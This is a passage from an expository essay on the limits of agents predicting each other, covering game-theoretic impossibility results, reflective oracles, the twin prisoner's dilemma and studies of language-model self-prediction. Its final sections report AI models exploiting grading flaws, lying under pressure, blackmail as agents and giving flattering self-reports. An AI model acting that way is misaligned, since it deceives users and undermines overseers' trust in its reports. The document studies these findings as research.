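Past behaviour reveals more when the observer has watched the agent pursue many different goals. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent that can handle a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy. The medical agent's choices could show what it expected to happen next if some of its goals required it to change a patient's blood pressure. Without such goals, its beliefs about the drug might remain hidden.

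The observer in the medical example fails because it doesn't know how the agent thinks blood pressure, treatment and recovery are connected. Evidence about these connections from inside the agent's network would work like the causal assumptions above, and could rule out model 1 or model 2. But it would have to be evidence about the model the agent actually uses, which a decoder does not always provide.

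The observer could also read the agent's reasoning or ask it what it would do, and a truthful, accurate answer would be enough to predict its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out because what a system says may not match what it does. In Zhang and Sarkar's games, models' moves often contradicted their written reasoning, which gives some reason for this caution.

Training data helps predict an agent's behaviour in a new situation only if it contains something that the behavioural record does not. A list of the same patients and outcomes adds nothing, because both models fit it. If the data also covers people taking the second drug, a grounded agent would know how they respond. Whether training data can support forecasts about agents more capable than the observer is a separate question.

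The most direct way to find out how an agent will behave in a new situation is to put it there and watch, as the researchers who attacked KataGo could. Bellot and colleagues' bounds matter most when such tests are too dangerous or there are too many situations to try.

An observer who cannot test the agent can still estimate how likely each prediction is. The bounds allow for every model that fits the record, however far-fetched, and Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds do not show which models are more likely. If the observer thinks model 1 is nine times as likely as model 2, and considers no others, it can predict B with 90 per cent confidence. But the two models give the same probability to every possible training record, so Bayes' rule will leave the odds at nine to one however many patients the agent treats. The confidence comes entirely from the prior, and if the prior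 is wrong, only a new kind of evidence can correct it.

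## Can two agents learn to predict each other?

Bellot and colleagues' medical agent chooses a treatment without considering what the observer expects. But many agents react to what others expect, and when two agents interact, each may be trying to predict the other.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a green light and a red light. Someone enters a prediction of which light will flash next, and the box flashes the other one. A few lines of code are enough to build it. The person entering the prediction is bound to be wrong, but an onlooker who sees the prediction can tell which light will flash.

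The box seems to conflict with determinism, the idea that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that an intellect could calculate the whole future if it knew every force and the position of every object. If this intellect had to enter a prediction into the box, that prediction should be correct, but the box would make it wrong.

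Ismael argues that determinism does not guarantee that an intellect inside the world could fully predict it. Past events determine what happens next only if nothing else exists that could interfere, and a predictor inside the world can't confirm this, however much data it collects. Also, no signal travels faster than light, so tomorrow's events depend partly on distant events that nobody here can know about today.

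Even a predictor with no such gaps in its knowledge would fail to predict the box, however much computing power it had, because its prediction helps determine what the box does. To work out which light will flash, the predictor has to know what it is going to predict, and whichever light it predicts, the other one will flash.

A prediction can sometimes be correct even when people react to it. Suppose a candidate would get 70 per cent of the vote if the published forecast were zero, and loses 0.3 points for every point in the forecast because confident supporters stay at home. A forecast of 60 per cent would produce a result of 52 per cent, and a forecast of 50 per cent would produce 55, but a forecast of about 54 per cent would come true. A prediction that remains correct after people have reacted to it is called a fixed point. The box has no fixed point because it accepts only two predictions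 and makes both false.

### Keeping the prediction secret

A predictor can keep someone from defying a prediction by hiding it until they have acted. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) imagines that Alice writes down what Bob will do, seals it in an envelope and lets Bob open it afterwards. She could also send him a cryptographic commitment, an encrypted message that he can't read until she gives him the key. Aaronson suggests that if Alice's predictions were reliably right, seeing them afterwards would change Bob's view of himself as much as hearing them in advance.

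People are fairly easy to predict in this way. Aaronson wrote a program in which users pressed the G and H keys in any order they liked. The program guessed each press by looking up which key had usually followed the previous few, and it was right about 70 per cent of the time.

Bob might try to work out what is in the envelope. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven used this idea to argue that nobody could predict certain choices, however much they knew or could calculate. He imagined a person who has all the predictor's information and wants to defy the predictor. This person can repeat the predictor's calculation, find out the prediction and do something else.

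Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), replied that either party can have enough time to compute, but not both. The predictor has to work out the result of everything the defier will calculate, and the defier has to do the same for the predictor. If simulating a calculation always takes longer than the calculation itself, the predictor needs more time than the defier and the defier needs more time than the predictor, so they can't both finish. A defier that runs out of time still has to do something, and a predictor with more time can calculate what that will be.

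The predictor's advantage can be small. Aaronson points out that a program can simulate any program that takes *n*² steps in about *n*^2.0001 steps, where *n* is the length of the input. Similarly, in level-k reasoning, a level-2 Odd can beat a level-1 Even, but the two players cannot each be one level above the other.

### Why two predictors cannot both be infallible

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves a limit that applies even when a predictor has unlimited computing power and keeps its predictions secret. Wolpert defines an inference device as anything that someone can set up in various ways and that then gives a yes-or-no answer. Forecasting computers, measuring instruments and memories can all be inference devices. A device can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, some setting guarantees a correct answer to whether the quantity has that value.

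No device can infer its own answers. If the question is whether the device is about to answer "no", both "yes" and "no" are wrong. This is true even if the device has been programmed with all the relevant facts.

The result about pairs of devices applies to those Wolpert calls distinguishable, meaning that any setting of one can occur together with any setting of the other. Suppose two such devices could infer each other. Someone could then set the first to answer correctly whether the second will say "no", and the second to answer correctly whether the first will say "yes". If the first says "yes", the second must say "no", but that answer is correct only if the first does not say "yes". If the first says "no", the second must say "yes", but that answer is correct only if the first says "yes". Both cases are contradictory, so at least one of the devices cannot infer the other.

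The proof doesn't depend on the laws of physics, so it would apply in any universe. Alice could still be certain of predicting Bob, as long as Bob can't also be certain of predicting Alice. Two devices could also answer most questions about each other correctly, because the proof rules out only a guarantee of being right on every question.

### When forecasts converge

In matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each secretly choose heads or tails, then reveal their choices. Even wants the two to match, so Even's choice is in effect a prediction of Odd's. If they play again, Odd can use all of Even's earlier choices to guess the next one.

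Game theorists say that two players learn to predict each other if the probabilities each gives to the other's next action come close to the true ones in almost all rounds. The players don't have to guess every action correctly. An opponent who chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin is easy to predict in this sense, because the true probability of each action is always one half.

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players learn to predict each other if their priors contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the policy the other actually follows. The players must also know their own payoffs, see every move and always play the best response to their beliefs. Since each is then responding to nearly correct forecasts, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

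A small example shows why a tiny prior is enough. Suppose Even gives a probability of 1/1,000 to the policy that Odd follows, and that policy never randomises. The product of the probabilities Even gave to Odd's actual moves can never fall below 1/1,000, because the correct policy alone contributes that much. Each time Even gives the actual move a probability of one half or less, the product falls by at least half. Ten such forecasts would bring it down to 1/1,024 or lower, so Even can make at most nine, however long the game lasts.

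Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the iterated prisoner's dilemma in which the grain of truth condition holds. They consider a list of policies that each cooperate until a set round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The list also includes Grim, which has no set round and defects only after the other player does. If a player believes the other follows a policy on this list, it does best to cooperate until the other seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect first. That policy is also on the list, so two such players have a grain of truth about each other. They end up either both cooperating forever or both defecting forever.

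The condition fails if the list also includes tit-for-tat. After a round in which both players defected, a patient player who suspects the other is playing tit-for-tat may want to cooperate once, because tit-for-tat would then cooperate again. No policy on the list cooperates after mutual defection. Adding one that does would change the beliefs, so the best response may change again.

### Why a grain of truth is hard to find

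The same difficulty appears in most games. The other player's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, so a suitable list of policies has to include the best responses to beliefs about the policies on that list.

Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), illustrate the problem, which the economist John Nachbar had identified in 1997. Suppose Even and Odd care only about the current round, and each believes the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. If Even starts with every bias equally likely and sees six heads in ten rounds, it predicts heads with probability 7/12, or about 58 per cent. Its best response is to show heads for certain. But Odd still believes Even is tossing a biased coin and gives heads a probability below 1. Over a long game, each player will show heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain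 in others. Neither behaves like a coin with a fixed bias, so neither player's prior contains a grain of truth.

Adding more policies to the lists does not remove the difficulty. Suppose Odd's best response to its beliefs is a policy that never randomises. Even could then win every round by working out Odd's next move and making the same one. Odd can't be learning to predict Even's moves in this case, because if it were, it would change its own moves and stop losing. Even wins by using Odd's own policy. If Even's list includes this policy and Odd's list contains the same policies, then Odd's list includes a policy that Odd can't learn to predict.

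Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise Nachbar's general result. In games like matching pennies, no set of policies can meet all of these conditions:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- Simple changes to a policy, such as swapping heads and tails, give another policy in the set.
- Each player always has a policy in the set that is close to a best response.
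- For every policy that randomises, the set contains one that never does and that takes only actions to which the randomising policy gives at least some minimum probability.

### Matching pennies with unknown prizes

Foster and Young wanted to know whether some cleverer way of learning could avoid the problem. They changed matching pennies so that the players compete for four different prizes:

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
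|---|---|---|
| Even shows heads | Odd buys Even an ice cream cone | Even buys Odd a coke |
| Even shows tails | Even buys Odd a bag of chips | Odd buys Even a milk shake |

Neither player knows how much the other values each prize. Their tastes never change, and at first they care only about the current round.

Suppose Odd has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds, ending on heads. Even predicts tails and so decides to show tails. But if Odd also predicts well, it expects Even to show tails and shows heads, so Even's prediction is wrong. With any pair of definite choices, one player loses the round and would have chosen differently with a good forecast. Both can forecast well only if at least one of them is randomising.

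A rational player randomises only when both actions are worth exactly the same to it. If heads is worth even slightly more, the player always shows heads. Suppose Odd thinks that Even will show heads with probability 0.127. The values that Odd places on the four outcomes then have to satisfy this equation:

0.127 × (buying the cone) + 0.873 × (getting the chips) = 0.127 × (getting the coke) + 0.873 × (buying the shake)

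The left side is what Odd expects from heads, and the right side is what it expects from tails. They are equal only if the difference between getting the coke and buying the cone is exactly 873/127 (about 6.87) times the difference between getting the chips and buying the shake. If Odd's tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of this exact ratio is zero.

Allowing for Odd's other possible forecasts doesn't change the result, because there are too few of them. Odd bases its forecast on its initial beliefs and the moves so far, and ten rounds can play out in only 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. Odd's own tastes don't affect the forecast, because they reveal nothing about Even's. Before any given round, there are therefore only finitely many ratios at which Odd would randomise. Across all rounds, the chance that Odd's tastes ever match one of these ratios is still zero. The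 same applies to Even, so in every round at least one player is making a bad forecast.

### The theorem and its conditions

James Jordan already used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead. Such players could use more complicated strategies, perhaps giving up some points now to influence what the other player does later.

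Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every Nash equilibrium gives every action some probability, as in matching pennies. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only its own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational, value future rounds less than the present one, and learn only from each other's actions. They may use any learning rule and begin with any beliefs. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

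The proof assumes that both players learn to predict and derives a conclusion that has probability zero. If both forecast well for a long stretch, neither can expect to win much, since one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss and each could break even by tossing a coin. Both must therefore randomise throughout the stretch, because a player who strongly favoured heads or tails would be easy to beat. But a player who is willing to randomise for that long must be indifferent between showing heads in every round of the stretch and showing tails in every round. If the stretch is long enough, raising the payoffs for heads always makes heads more attractive, so with everything else fixed the player is indifferent at no more than one payoff level, and a random payoff has probability zero of equalling it.

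Foster and Young also consider other finite games, with any number of players. If the random amounts come from a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, they can make any such game resemble matching pennies, so the players have a positive probability of failing in the same way.

### What the theorem leaves open

Even when the players fail to predict each other, an outside observer may find regular patterns in their play. With fictitious play, for example, the overall share of heads approaches the equilibrium while the players keep misjudging each other's next move, as the two rock-paper-scissors programs did.

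A forecast can also be correct on average across possible opponents but wrong for each one. Suppose half of all possible Odds are certain to show heads in the next round, and the other half are certain to show tails. Until Even knows which kind it faces, its best forecast is a 50 per cent chance of heads, but the true probability for its opponent is either 0 or 1. Foster and Young's result holds even for players whose forecasts are correct on average in this sense.

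The theorem depends on the players being uncertain about each other's payoffs. If both play for a dollar and value money in the same way, each knows that the equilibrium is to toss a fair coin, so they can both do that and forecast each other perfectly. The theorem also assumes perfect rationality, since a player who tossed a coin whenever two actions were nearly equal would not need an exact tie. The players learn only from each other's moves, so the result does not cover agents that can inspect each other's programs.

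In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players can predict each other perfectly even if the payoffs change slightly. Neither gains by being unpredictable, so both can defect in every round.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

If Even and Odd can read each other's programs, each could try to run the other's program and choose the best response. But Even's program would then run Odd's program, which would run Even's, and so on without end. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that avoids this regress.

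A program queries the oracle about whether some program will output 1 with a probability greater than a given number. That program may itself use the oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than the number and "no" if it is smaller. If they are equal, it can give either answer or choose at random. It also has some freedom in how it answers about programs that may run forever without giving an output.

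Leike and colleagues give an example much like Ismael's box. A program queries the oracle about whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half. It outputs 0 if the oracle answers "yes" and 1 if the oracle answers "no". Always answering "yes" would be wrong because the program would never output 1, and always answering "no" would be wrong because the program would always output 1. Answering "yes" 70 per cent of the time doesn't work either, because the program would then output 1 with probability 0.3, and the oracle would have to answer "no" every time.

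The only solution is for the oracle to answer "yes" with probability one half. The program then outputs 1 with probability one half, which is the one case where the oracle may answer at random. This is a fixed point, like the 54 per cent forecast in the election. The forecast probability is exactly right, even though nobody can tell which output will come next.

Agents can use the oracle to choose their moves. Suppose an agent gives heads an expected value of 0.6 and tails 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. It describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.55 and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than one half. The oracle answers "yes", so the agent shows heads. If tails were worth more, the answer would be "no" and the agent would show tails. If the two were worth the same, the oracle could answer at random, and the agent would then randomise too,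 as a player of matching pennies has to do in equilibrium.

### A list that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues consider the set of all policies that a program can follow with access to a particular reflective oracle. The set includes every policy that an ordinary program can follow, as well as best responses to beliefs about the set, because a program can use the oracle to compute those responses. An agent that gives every policy in the set positive probability therefore has a grain of truth about another agent that reasons in the same way.

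This is enough when the agents know the game they are playing, but it may not be when they don't. Leike and colleagues describe two agents that play matching pennies without knowing the rules. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The first wins when the coins match, so it wins two thirds of the rounds. Either agent could win every round by changing its policy if the other kept its own. But each began with a strong belief that any departure from its routine would bring zero reward forever, so neither changes its policy and finds out that the belief is false.

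Thompson sampling avoids this trap. From time to time, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its posterior and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. It occasionally tries even unlikely hypotheses, so it keeps exploring. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this in any game that a program can simulate, the probability that each one's policy is close to a best response approaches 1.

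The agents may still be wrong about situations that never arose, such as how a steady cooperator would respond to a defection.

Leike and colleagues also stated that agents who know the game and best-respond to their beliefs would meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition, but they did not fully prove it. Wyeth and colleagues prove it. They show that in any repeated game with computable payoffs, such agents eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. The agents don't need to know that the others reason in the same way, as Leike and colleagues had thought. In matching pennies, agents that care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

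Wyeth and colleagues also extend the result for unknown games to agents with any finite number of actions. The game may be one endless interaction instead of a repeated round, and the agents don't need to know at the start that other agents exist. They only have to consider every environment that a program with the oracle could produce, since some of those environments contain other agents.

These results don't contradict the earlier impossibility theorems, because each theorem relies on an assumption that fails here. Nachbar's last condition requires every randomising policy to have a suitable counterpart that never randomises. Wyeth and colleagues construct a policy without one. They number all possible programs, and in round *t* their policy uses the oracle to do the opposite of what program *t* would do. So any program that never randomises eventually makes a move this policy would never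 make.

Foster and Young draw payoffs at random from a continuous range, where a program can compute almost none of the values exactly. Wyeth and colleagues allow only payoffs that a program can compute. The oracle's freedom in handling programs that never finish also affects the agents' beliefs, and can make two actions exactly equal in value. Such a tie has probability zero when payoffs are drawn at random.

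### What the oracle costs

No program can fully implement a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one such oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. The program starts with rough answers to a few questions, then adds questions and precision, revising earlier answers that turn out to be inconsistent. Its output doesn't show when an answer is final, so someone who stops it after a year can't tell whether the approximation is excellent or poor.

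The theorems also put no limit on how many rounds the agents need to learn. In the earlier example, a prior of 1 in 1,000 allowed at most nine forecasts that gave Odd's actual move a probability of one half or less. But an agent that considers every possible program has to give most of them extremely small priors. For a prior of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the same calculation allows up to 1,000 such forecasts, at any point in the game.

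Learning to predict each other does not necessarily help the agents. In the prisoner's dilemma that Leike and colleagues study, both players may learn to expect defection and then defect forever. Their forecasts are then correct, but both earn less than they would by cooperating.

The strongest assumption is that all the agents use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can differ in how they break ties and how they treat programs that never finish. An agent with any of them can learn to predict every ordinary program. But if Odd used a different oracle from Even, a program with Even's oracle might be unable to carry out Odd's policy, and Even's prior might then contain no grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that the shared-oracle assumption is hard to justify. They speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single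 mind.

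## Are similar agents easier to predict?

An agent that knows little about another can guess what the other will do by considering what it would do itself in the same position. This takes little effort because the agent already has the model it needs, and it can work in situations neither agent has met before. For example, a chess player can guess a stranger's reply by looking for a good move from the stranger's side of the board.

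An agent can guess what another will do by asking what it would do itself, but the guess is only as good as the likeness between them. A much stronger player will expect replies that a weaker opponent never finds. KataGo predicted every opponent's moves as if it were playing itself, although its attackers played quite differently. The agent also has to correct for differences in goals and information. In matching pennies, Even wants the coins to match, so to predict Odd it would have to imagine wanting them to differ. Exact copies can also behave differently. Two copies of Grok 3 read the same coordinates in opposite orders.

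### Predicting oneself as part of the world

Most agents in game theory model the other player but not themselves, and treat their own action as a free choice made from outside the model. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that predicts its own actions along with its observations. Each of its hypotheses, called a universe, covers the agent's own policy and everything else, including the other agents. The agent applies Bayes' rule after each observation and each of its own actions.

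Suppose such an agent is about to play a one-round prisoner's dilemma. It assigns probability 0.45 to the universe where both players cooperate, 0.45 to the one where both defect, and 0.05 to each of the two mixed cases. At first it expects the other player to cooperate with probability 0.5. If it then learns that it will cooperate itself, that probability rises to 0.45 ÷ 0.5, or 0.9. The agent's action doesn't influence the other player, but it is evidence about which universe the agent is in.

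Meulemans and colleagues use this link to define functional similarity, the degree to which two agents' policies carry information about each other. For a two-player game, the similarity within one universe is

log₂ [probability of the two policies together ÷ (probability of one policy × probability of the other)]

In the example, this comes to log₂(0.45 ÷ 0.25), or 0.85 bits, if both cooperate, and −2.3 bits if only one does. The probability-weighted average over all four universes is 0.53 bits. It would be 0 if the policies were independent and 1 if the agent were sure that the other player would match it.

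The formula measures how much one player's choice helps predict the other's, not how similar their choices are. Two players who are certain to do opposite things also score 1 bit, and two who act alike most of the time can score zero. For example, if each independently cooperates with probability 0.9, they will match 82 per cent of the time, but knowing one's choice doesn't help predict the other's.

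Expecting similarity can speed up learning. The agent's total expected prediction error, over any number of rounds, is at most log₂(1 ÷ the prior probability of the true universe). If both players cooperate, that limit is 1.15 bits for the agent above and 2 bits for one that treats the two policies as unrelated. In a mixed case, the limit is 4.3 bits for the agent that expects similarity and still 2 bits for the other. Averaged over all universes according to the agent's own prior, linked beliefs never predict worse than separate ones, but they can predict worse if that prior is wrong.

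### Why a preference for simplicity favours similar agents

Meulemans and colleagues argue that similarity is common because agents often share an origin, such as the same base model or the same genes, or independently reach the same solution to a problem. They also derive similarity from a general preference for simple hypotheses. Their agent uses a Solomonoff prior, which roughly halves a universe's probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that produces it.

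Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent. A universe with two unrelated agents of this size takes about 2,000 bits to describe, while one with two copies of the same agent takes 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to use the program twice. A Solomonoff prior gives more weight to shorter descriptions, so the universe with two copies gets far more weight than a universe with the agent and any particular unrelated one. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior always links an agent's policy to its surroundings, and that for some pairs the similarity can be arbitrarily large.

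Even so, an agent shouldn't necessarily expect to meet its copy. There are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of that length, so the universes with strangers may together outweigh the ones with copies.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main convergence result extends Kalai and Lehrer's. If the agent's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning here that it gives the true universe positive probability, the agent's predictions of its own and everyone else's actions become accurate. Meulemans and colleagues meet this condition with reflective oracles or a similar device of their own. The agent must also have a "grain of uncertainty", giving every action some probability after every history. Otherwise it could not work out what to infer from an action it had given zero probability.

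In a repeated game where players see every move and know their own payoffs, agents that meet both conditions approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent follows the best policy given its beliefs, including those about what its own actions reveal, and its beliefs almost exactly match how the game goes. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, this equilibrium can include cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

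The guarantee holds only for agents that have unlimited computing power and all share one oracle. Even then, untested beliefs can trap them in a routine, as happened to Leike and colleagues' matching pennies players. For instance, an agent might take any departure from its routine as a sign that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in any deterministic environment, any policy that never randomises is the best response under some beliefs of this kind.

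### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The best-known case of functional similarity is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. Suppose that, whichever move the agent makes, the other player makes the same one with probability *p*. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected values are

cooperating: 3*p*

defecting: *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*

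Cooperating is better when 3*p* is greater than 5 − 4*p*, which is true when *p* is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Against an exact copy, *p* is 1, so cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1.

Working out which action has the higher expected score requires the probability of a match given each action, not just the overall match rate. The two independent players who each cooperate 90 per cent of the time match more than 5/7 of the time, but either one would expect 2.7 points from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting.

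Meulemans and colleagues also show how copies can discover that they are copies. Suppose two identical agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is a copy, and otherwise expects an unrelated policy that, in the first few rounds, is equally likely to cooperate or defect. At the start *p*, the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, is 0.55, so both defect. Because a copy always makes the same choice and an unrelated policy does so only half the time, each matching round is evidence of a copy. After three such rounds *p* has risen to 0.59, 0.65 and then 0.74, and both cooperate in the fourth.

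The outcome depends on the agents' prior. If they thought that half of all unrelated policies defect forever, a run of joint defections would be weak evidence that the other agent is a copy. They would never put the probability of a copy above 18 per cent, and they would keep defecting.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory recommends the action that an agent would most like to learn it had taken, so the calculation with *p* is correct under this theory. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. The calculation is wrong under this theory because the agent's choice has no effect on the twin's.

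The causal case for defecting starts from the fact that the agent can't change whether its twin cooperates or defects. Defecting is then better either way, as in any single round of the game. If the twin cooperates with probability *x*, the expected gain from defecting is 2*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + *x*, which is always positive. On this view, the agent's cooperation may be evidence that the twin will cooperate, but it does nothing to make the twin cooperate.

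Evidential decision theorists reply that deliberating does not break the link between twins in the way that holding a barometer's needle breaks its link with air pressure. Any reasoning that leads the agent to defect leads its copy to defect too, so the payoffs of 5 and 0, which require different choices, never occur. Twins who reason evidentially cooperate and get 3 points each, while twins who reason causally defect and get 1 each. Meulemans and colleagues accept causal decision theory for an agent that is separate from the system it models. They argue that an agent inside that system discards accurate information if it treats its own choice as an intervention.

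A causal theorist can reply that evidential twins do well only because each has a cooperative opponent, and that either could have earned 5 by defecting. The dispute is therefore about whether an agent may hold its twin's choice fixed while it considers acting differently. Exact copies in exactly the same situation can never choose differently, but agents that are merely similar can, so the evidential case for them depends on how large *p* is.

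### Can language models predict themselves?

An agent can use itself as a model of another only if it knows what it would do. People often seem to have privileged access to facts about themselves, a way of knowing them that nobody else has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without watching their own behavior.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for something similar in language models. They asked a model to predict a property of its reply to a hypothetical prompt, such as the reply's second character or whether it would favour wealth, without writing out any reasoning. They had first trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the examples were the only source of knowledge about that behaviour, neither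 model should consistently predict it better on new tasks.

| Model whose replies were the target | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

More examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent. Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to reply more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Where its replies changed, it predicted the new ones with 35.4 per cent accuracy and the old ones with 21.7 per cent. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its reply internally and then identifies the property it was asked about.

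The models' ability to predict their own behaviour was narrow. Before training, GPT-4o scored 32.6 per cent, about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even trained models could not predict features of their long replies, such as the name of a story's main character. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give up an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent. Training also did not clearly improve how well models coordinated with copies of themselves.

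### Similarity as an alternative explanation

A model may predict itself best simply because no other model is as similar to it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this explanation with 21 open models from four families, including some that differed only in the random seed used to train them.

The researchers measured each model's preference between two sentences both by comparing the probabilities it gave them and by asking it which one was grammatical or better English. They then checked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities more closely than they matched another model's, after allowing for how similar the two models' probabilities were. They did the same with 4,000 examples of choices between two possible next words.

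A model's answers generally matched another model's probabilities better when the two models were more alike. After accounting for similarity, the researchers found no further advantage for a model judging itself. In the grammar test, a model's answers correlated only weakly even with its own probabilities (at most 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match).

Song and colleagues did not train the models to predict themselves, so their result does not rule out an ability that appears only after training. It does show that Binder and colleagues' comparison is incomplete, because Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways. A fairer test would compare Llama with a nearly identical model.

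Another experiment found that models had no advantage in judging themselves. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), four models each wrote a sentence and judged whether their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, was high or low. They did no better than chance, and no better than other models that read the same sentences. The four models nearly always answered "high" when the prompt called for a "crazy" sentence.

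### The 2026 reassessments

Later studies disagree about whether any privileged access remains. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) made a comparison like Binder and colleagues' with two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each learned to judge claims about its own behaviour and about the other's. The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the one trained on its own.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found the opposite with explanations. A model's explanation of its own answer helped outside models predict its behaviour more than an explanation written by a model from another family, even a stronger one. But because the other explanations came from different families, this comparison, like Binder and colleagues', can't separate privileged access from family resemblance.

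Researchers can also change a model's internal state and test whether it detects the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted patterns representing particular concepts into the internal activity of Claude models. With the best settings, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also tested cases in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these cases as tampering too, so they may have detected only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models.

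Singh and colleagues accept that the models Binder and colleagues studied may simulate their own replies, but deny that this is introspection in the strong sense of representing one's own internal states. Simulation would still be enough to predict a similar agent, because a model that can work out its own reply can use it as a guess at the other agent's, whether or not it represents how it reached that reply.

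The broadest test concerns behaviour across many situations instead of single replies. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared twelve entries from six laboratories on nine evaluations. Three of the models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, each counted twice, once with a low level of reasoning switched on and once without. For each model, the researchers measured how often a behaviour occurred under different conditions, such as how often it gave up a correct answer in each school subject when a user objected. They then correlated these rates with several kinds of prediction:

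| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves with the same questions, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

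When models saw the exact questions, their predictions about themselves correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). Asking about "you" mostly made the answers more flattering. When answering from a description, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour that were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, frontier models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models, although the data could not rule out a small improvement.

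These results don't contradict those of Binder and colleagues. A model may be able to simulate one short reply internally, but that wouldn't show how often it gives way to users across hundreds of conversations.

### How far similarity reaches across model families

Blandfort and Pawar's best predictor required no self-knowledge at all. It used only what other models had done, and its accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour:

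| Behaviour | Correlation with other models' average |
|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is graded | 0.89 |
| Answering questions correctly | 0.83 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.73 |
| Giving up a correct answer | 0.67 |
| Misusing tools | 0.46 |
| Treating demographic groups differently | 0.31 |
| Harmful acts as an agent, such as blackmail | 0.30 |
| Breaking policy as an agent, two tests | 0.38 and −0.09 |

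Models from different laboratories find the same subjects hard and tend to exploit grading flaws in the same situations. An agent that knows how a few models behave in these areas can predict a new model's pattern fairly well. But in long tasks where agents have to follow a policy, up to about 97 per cent of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, so experience with one family helps little in predicting another. An agent that knows only its own behaviour would probably predict less accurately than one that knows several models, because averaging over several models reduces the effect of each one's peculiarities.

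The correlations show which situations make a behaviour more common, not how common it is. Two models could exploit flaws in the same tasks even if one did so ten times as often as the other.

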